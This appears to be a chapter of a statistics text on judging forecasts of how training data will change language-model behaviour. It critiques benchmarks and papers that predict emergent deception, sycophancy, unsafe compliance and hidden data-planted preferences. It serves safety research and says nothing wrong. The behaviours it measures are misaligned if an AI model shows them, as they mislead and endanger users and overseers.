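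Resampling by run is less reliable when there are few runs. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual clustered intervals were too narrow in small samples, and the bootstrap also did poorly. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters was reliable at every sample size. The main simulations favored this model because they generated data from its own starting assumptions, but in further tests with other assumptions it generally still did no worse than the usual method. An interval from resampling whole runs may therefore be somewhat too narrow with 27 runs, and especially with nine datasets.

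When runs share both datasets and models, an alternative is a random-effects model, which separately estimates the variation between datasets and between models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one such model reproduces the paired and clustered formulas of *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and extends them to more than two models.

### Shuffling whole runs

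To get a p-value, a researcher can shuffle outcomes between runs, keeping each run's outcomes together. Each shuffle scores the calls for one run against the outcomes of another, with each metric still matched to itself. This preserves the usual direction of each metric and the tendency of metrics to move together, and breaks only the link between a run and its results. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a hit rate at least as high as the real one.

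A comparison with a rival rule works similarly. Suppose a forecaster and a rule differ on 24 cases spread over six runs.

| Run | Forecaster wins | Rule wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The forecaster wins 20 of the 24 cases, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0015. But if the forecaster and the baseline are equally good and the cases within a run are correlated, only the sign of each run's difference is random. With six runs, there are $2^6 = 64$ equally likely sign patterns. The actual differences add up to +16, and only the pattern with all six positive gives a higher total. Another two patterns give −16 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/64, or 0.06.

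Chandrahas's library includes this sign-flipping test for single questions and tries every pattern of signs when there are 12 or fewer questions. Flipping signs by run instead of by question makes the test valid for related calls. It also limits what a small study can show, because five runs cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06, however many metrics the researcher measures on each run.

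### What a low p-value leaves open

A forecaster can have a low p-value but only a tiny advantage. With 10,000 independent calls, a hit rate of 51% has a p-value just below 0.05, but such a forecaster would hardly change anyone's decisions. The confidence interval is more useful, especially if the researcher has decided beforehand how large an advantage would be worth having. For 61 hits in 100 calls, the interval runs from 51% to 70%, so the forecaster's advantage could be negligible or valuable.

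In small studies, a significant score usually exaggerates the forecaster's advantage. A forecaster whose true hit rate is 60% needs at least 15 hits in 20 (75%) to reach significance, and the average hit rate among significant results is 78%. Someone who reads only about those results would think the forecaster's lead over a coin was nearly three times as large as it is.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher counted every call and made each one before knowing the outcome. Suppose a researcher gets 13 of 20 calls right (p = 0.26), then drops three of the misses, perhaps because those training runs looked odd. The record becomes 13 of 17, and the p-value falls to 0.049. This can happen without any dishonesty, because odd training runs are easy to find and people look harder for them when a prediction has failed.

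A dated, public record made before training prevents most of these problems. It should contain each call, the exact metric and settings, the treatment of changes near zero, the rival rule, the statistical test and the number of calls after which the test ends. If that number isn't fixed in advance, a researcher can keep adding calls until the p-value falls below 0.05. The record also shows whether a one-sided test was planned from the start and how a probe's sign was meant to be read.

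Most forecasting studies, including AlignmentForecastBench, instead apply a method to runs whose results already exist. Holding back a test set, as Chen and colleagues did, is a good substitute if no choice depends on that set. They report that they fixed every choice before their single evaluation on it, but readers have to take their word for this, whereas anyone can check the date on a list of calls. Researchers may be tempted to choose a version by its test score even when the gain is small. Among the versions of their formula that Chen and colleagues later compared on the test cases, the best scored 0.809 and the one with all four signals scored 0.797.

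## Probabilities, sizes and costs

A forecaster who predicts "rise" may be 51% or 99% sure, and may expect the metric to move by one point or by fifty. A hit rate counts all of these predictions the same way. Forecasts that state a probability or a size give a scorer more to check, but they need a baseline other than a 50% hit rate.

### The Brier score of a constant forecast

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for a rise and 0 for anything else, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of a rise scores 0.04 if the metric rises and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

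If rises are more or less common than that, another constant does better. When a share $r$ of the metrics rise and the forecaster always gives the probability $c$, the score is

$$r(1-c)^2 + (1-r)c^2 = r(1-r) + (c-r)^2$$

The best constant prediction is the base rate $r$, which scores $r(1-r)$. In the running example, where 80 of 100 interventions raised the metric, the score is 0.16.

A bare direction call amounts to a forecast of 0% or 100%, so its Brier score is just the share of wrong calls. Ada and Ben, who were each right 75% of the time, both score 0.25. Suppose they instead give probabilities that match their records. Ada says 82% where she used to call "rise" and 67% where she used to call "fall". Ben says 100% and 56%. Ada now scores 0.157, hardly better than the constant, while Ben scores 0.111. (These probabilities use hindsight. In practice they would have to come from earlier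 calls.)

Noisy measurements limit how low the score can go. In the earlier example with true changes of 2 points, the measured sign is wrong 31% of the time. A forecaster who knows every true direction should therefore give probabilities of 69% or 31%, which would score 0.214. Giving 100% or 0% would score 0.31, worse than always giving 50%.

### Brier scores on AlignmentForecastBench

The failure mode emerged in 95 of the benchmark's 426 test cases, or 22.3%, so the best constant forecast scores 0.173. Nobody knew that share in advance, but a forecaster who always used the share from the earlier cases (574 of 2,336, or 24.6%) would have scored 0.174. Even a constant that is ten percentage points off the actual share adds only 0.01 to the score.

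The table compares the scores that Chen and colleagues report with the scores of several constant predictions. The last column gives the improvement over a constant prediction of 24.6%, as a percentage of that prediction's score.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | −44 |
| Always 0% | 0.223 | −28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.206 | −19 |
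| Inkling, without training on past results | 0.190 | −9 |
| Inkling, trained on its own reasoning | 0.177 | −2 |
| Always 24.6% | 0.174 | 0 |
| Inkling, trained on outcomes | 0.165 | 5 |
| Base rate of each failure mode | 0.153 | 12 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.148 | 15 |
| Four-signal forecaster | 0.134 | 23 |

Three of these AI forecasters beat 0.25 but lose to a single number copied from the earlier cases. The four-signal forecaster beats every constant. Its lead over the benchmark's base rate rule is 0.019, or about half its lead over the constant. (In one of their comparisons, Chen and colleagues print 0.140 instead of 0.134 for a version of the four-signal forecaster, which would narrow the lead further.)

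Brier scores also improve when the question gets easier. Chen and colleagues rescored their forecaster with a stricter label, which requires a rise of more than 2 points, and its score improved from 0.134 to 0.118. But only 81 cases count as "yes" under that label, and the score of the best constant forecast also improves, from 0.173 to 0.154. The forecaster beats the constant by about 23% under both labels. Its AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.828, so it ranked the cases somewhat better, but nearly all of the Brier score's improvement came from the lower base rate.

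### Good ranking with poor probabilities

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the four-signal forecaster when it had the same four numbers, but its Brier score was worse than the constant's. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If someone gives 90% to every case that turns out "yes" and 60% to every case that turns out "no", the ranking is perfect and the AUROC is 1. But the Brier score on the benchmark's test set would be 0.282, because 60% is a very poor forecast for something that doesn't happen.

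This kind of error is easy to correct if past outcomes are available. A researcher can check how often the failure mode emerged when the model gave a probability of 60%, and replace 60% with that share. The four-signal formula already includes this kind of correction, because Chen and colleagues fitted it to thousands of earlier outcomes. The prompted models were given the labelling rule only in words, without the size of rise it required for a given model. Finding that size takes six harmless training runs on the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that this missing information may explain part of the prompted models' poor calibration, but they did not test it.

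Calibration means that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. To measure it, Chen and colleagues group similar forecasts and average the gap between the forecast and the actual share in each group. The gap was 5 percentage points for the four-signal forecaster and 11 to 12 for frontier models without the signals. But forecasts can be well calibrated without distinguishing between datasets. Forecasting 24.6% for every dataset gives a gap of only 2.3 points, smaller than any of these.

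### Sizes and correlation

When forecasters predict the size of each change, researchers often score the predictions by their correlation with the actual changes. Suppose the predicted changes are +1, +2 and +3 points, and the actual changes are −3, −2 and −1. The correlation is perfect even though every predicted direction is wrong.

$R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcomes that the predictions explain, can have the same blind spot. Researchers often compute it by squaring the correlation, which gives 1 in this example. The stricter version compares the squared errors with those of someone who always predicts the average outcome:

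$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum(\text{actual} - \text{average})^2} = 1 - \frac{48}{2} = -23$$

A simpler baseline is to predict no change. Its errors here are 3, 2 and 1 points, an average of 2, while the forecaster is off by 4 points each time. This baseline can't replace the baselines for direction because it doesn't predict one, but a size forecast that doesn't beat it is of little use.

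### What preference training amplifies

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting the inside of AI models, describes a method for predicting from the pairs alone which behaviours this training will amplify or suppress. It claims that its predictions match what the model learns with an $R^2$ of 0.9.

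The "behaviours" behind that figure are groups of internal features. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind the announcement, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They grouped features that tend to be active together and predicted each group's change from how much more often its features were active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They then trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's preference pairs and compared its answers before and after training.

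The $R^2$ of 0.9 is between these predicted and measured changes in features. A second version of the method, which predicts how answers to particular kinds of prompt will change, reached 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure to how rare those prompts are, since they often make up only about 0.1% of the data.

This is impressive for a prediction made without training, but it doesn't measure how often the method correctly predicts whether a safety metric will rise or fall. Bhalla and colleagues treat the $R^2$ as a correlation, which doesn't give the share of groups whose direction was predicted correctly. Many of the directions were probably right, because groups that were more active in preferred answers tended to become more active after training. The prompts for the comparison came from Dolci too, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar prompts.

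Some of their scores are relative. To find where the data most favours a concept, they subtract how much the data favours it elsewhere. If preferred answers contain links 10 percentage points more often than rejected ones in most of the data, but only 4 points more often in answers about cooking, cooking gets a score of −6, even though training on those answers also teaches the model to add links. This method is useful for finding unusual parts of a dataset, but the sign of the score no longer predicts whether training will make the concept more or less common.

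Bhalla and colleagues also measured behaviour directly. Their method showed that Dolci often rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall after training. They also tested four narrower behaviours that the method had flagged, including sycophancy about physics and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. All four became more common, as predicted, but the researchers had chosen these predictions from the strongest signals, and all were for an increase.

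Goodfire expected overall sycophancy to rise and was surprised when its tests showed roughly no change. Sycophancy had increased, but only in response to nonsensical or pseudo-profound physics questions, where the trained model praised the user. A prediction of whether the overall metric would rise or fall would have missed this, even if someone had understood the data perfectly.

### Data2Behavior against simple guesses

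Wang and colleagues predict rates of behaviour, in a task they call Data2Behavior. Their method feeds a model's average internal response to the training data back into the model. They compare it with a keyword search, GPT-4o's judgement of the data, and a version that feeds in random numbers instead.

These comparison methods are very weak. For the four hidden preferences described earlier (pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan and New York City), the keyword search and GPT-4o predicted 0% every time, although the untrained model already named New York as its favourite place 75.8% of the time. Guessing that nothing will change is a better baseline for the size of a change, and always predicting a rise is a better one for its direction. The next table shows both comparisons on Qwen3-14B, for the preferences and for the rate of unsafe answers after four other kinds of training.

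| | Preferences | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right directions, Data2Behavior method | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Right directions, always "rise" | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average error, Data2Behavior method (points) | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| Average error, "no change" (points) | 46.0 | 4.2 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual changes | +0.79 | −0.32 |

The method predicted a rise in all eight cases, so always answering "rise" would have given the same directions. Its errors are only slightly smaller than those from predicting no change. Each column has only four cases, so the correlations mean little, but they show how much correlation and direction accuracy can differ in real results. For unsafe answers, the method predicted every direction correctly but got the order of the sizes mostly wrong. Its highest prediction was 52.1%, for harmless instructions without any safety topics, but the highest actual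 rate was 47.9%, after training on secure code.

The only prediction with the wrong direction was for New York. After placebo training, which used ordinary data without the hidden preference, the model named New York 0.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% after training on data with the preference. The preference may therefore have raised the rate slightly, as predicted, while both kinds of training lowered it by more than 70 points. The forecast of 83% was far too high whichever baseline is used.

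The direction of a forecast can also depend on how strongly Wang and colleagues add the average response. With four examples from the Reagan data, a strength of 2 raised the predicted rate from 9.4% to 17.6%, but a strength of 3 lowered it to zero because the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. None of the settings they list for this preference gave a prediction above 21.4%, while the actual rate was 98.4%. They kept the best result from a range of strengths, so a fair test would have to choose the strength on other datasets first.

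### Values that move together

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with public training data. They define the model's values as the considerations, such as respect for intellectual property or a taste for luxury, that influence its answers to subjective questions. To predict how preference training would change each value, they took the difference between the model's internal activity on preferred and rejected answers and measured how far it pointed in that value's direction. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741.

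The researchers caution that a positive score alone doesn't mean the model will express a value more. The direction they extract for a value may contain a general component that many datasets share, so nearly any training would seem to promote the value. They use the scores only to rank the changes. Finding the score that corresponds to no change would require training the same model on other datasets, as in placebo training.

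The outcomes in this work are relative too. The researchers compared 265 values in pairs and fit a rating for each, as in chess. Adding the same number to every rating would not change any predicted result. A rise in a value's rating means that the model favours it more relative to the other values, which is different from a behaviour occurring more often.

Sun and colleagues also found that most of the change during preference training came from a single shift, a lower propensity to refuse requests. Their method, they write, is likely picking up on this simpler factor. Values that a model often expresses by refusing fell together, so someone who knew only that refusals would become rarer could have predicted much of the ranking. A correlation across 265 values can therefore rest largely on one correct direction call. The researchers used this refusal ranking as a comparison across several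 models and datasets, and their method sometimes beat it. (The same question applies to Goodfire's $R^2$. If a few broad changes, such as more formatting, moved many groups of features at once, the number of independent successes would be much smaller than the number of groups.)

For one dataset, even the predicted direction of the broad shift was wrong. The dataset consisted of pairs in which people had preferred the less harmful answer, so the scores predicted more safety, but the model became less safe. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but much less safe than what the model would have written itself. Comparing only the two answers in each pair cannot reveal this.

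### When to raise an alarm

A developer deciding whether to act on a forecast also has to consider how much time each kind of mistake would waste. Suppose an audit of the training data takes one day and always finds the problem in time to avoid repairs. Without an audit, repairing a model that training has made more deceptive takes ten days. A false alarm then wastes one day, and a missed rise in deception takes nine days longer to deal with than one that an audit catches.

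Let $p$ be the probability of a rise, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the extra cost of a missed rise. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and staying silent one of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The alarm is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}} = \frac{1}{1+9} = 10\%$$

The threshold is 50% only when the two mistakes are equally bad, and the hit rate ranks forecasters by usefulness only in that case. With a threshold of 10%, the developer should audit many datasets that will probably turn out to be harmless. For example, the four-signal forecaster gives a 12% chance of emergence when all its signals are average, which is enough for an alarm.

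Suppose 20 of 100 datasets would make a model more deceptive. Cara raises the alarm for 10 datasets, 8 of them correctly. Dan raises it for 42, 18 of them correctly. False alarms and missed rises in deception both lead to lost days.

| | Missed rises | False alarms | Hit rate (%) | Cost (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 12 | 2 | 86 | 110 |
| Dan | 2 | 24 | 74 | 42 |
| Never raise the alarm | 20 | 0 | 80 | 180 |
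| Always raise the alarm | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

Following Dan costs the least, even though his hit rate is lower than Cara's and lower than that of someone who never raises the alarm. Cara has the highest hit rate, but following her costs a developer more than auditing everything. The baseline for a decision is therefore whichever constant policy costs less, auditing everything or auditing nothing. Here it is auditing everything, which has a hit rate of only 20%.

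The ranking depends on how bad a missed rise is compared with a false alarm. Following Dan is better than following Cara if a missed rise is more than 2.2 times as bad. If it is more than 28 times as bad, auditing everything is better than following either. A researcher who doesn't know the ratio can report the range of ratios in which a forecaster beats both constant policies, which for Dan is from about 1.3 to 28.

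Cara may know more than you can tell from her calls. If she calls "rise" only when she thinks a rise is more likely than not, a dataset with a 40% risk gets the same call as one with a 1% risk. If she gave her probabilities, the developer could audit every dataset above 10%. For this to work, her probabilities have to be calibrated, or the developer has to learn from past cases which of her figures corresponds to a real risk of 10%.

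The calculation also assumes that an alarm leads to an effective response, which even a correct forecast doesn't guarantee. If an audit prevents only half of the damage, the threshold doubles to 20%. Chen and colleagues tested one response by using their forecaster to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 UltraChat conversations before training. On two of four models, this led to less misalignment than deleting the same number of examples at random. Random deletion did better on GPT-4.1, and the fourth model had almost no misalignment to remove. When an AI auditor held long conversations with versions of GPT-4.1, the benefit over leaving the data alone was indistinguishable from zero.

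Larger rises are often more harmful. One dataset might have a 90% chance of raising deception by 1 point, and another a 10% chance of raising it by 40 points. The best direction calls are "rise" for the first and "no rise" for the second. But if the metric otherwise stays the same, the expected rise is 0.9 points for the first and 4 points for the second. A developer with time for only one audit should therefore probably audit the second dataset, even though the best call for it is "no rise".
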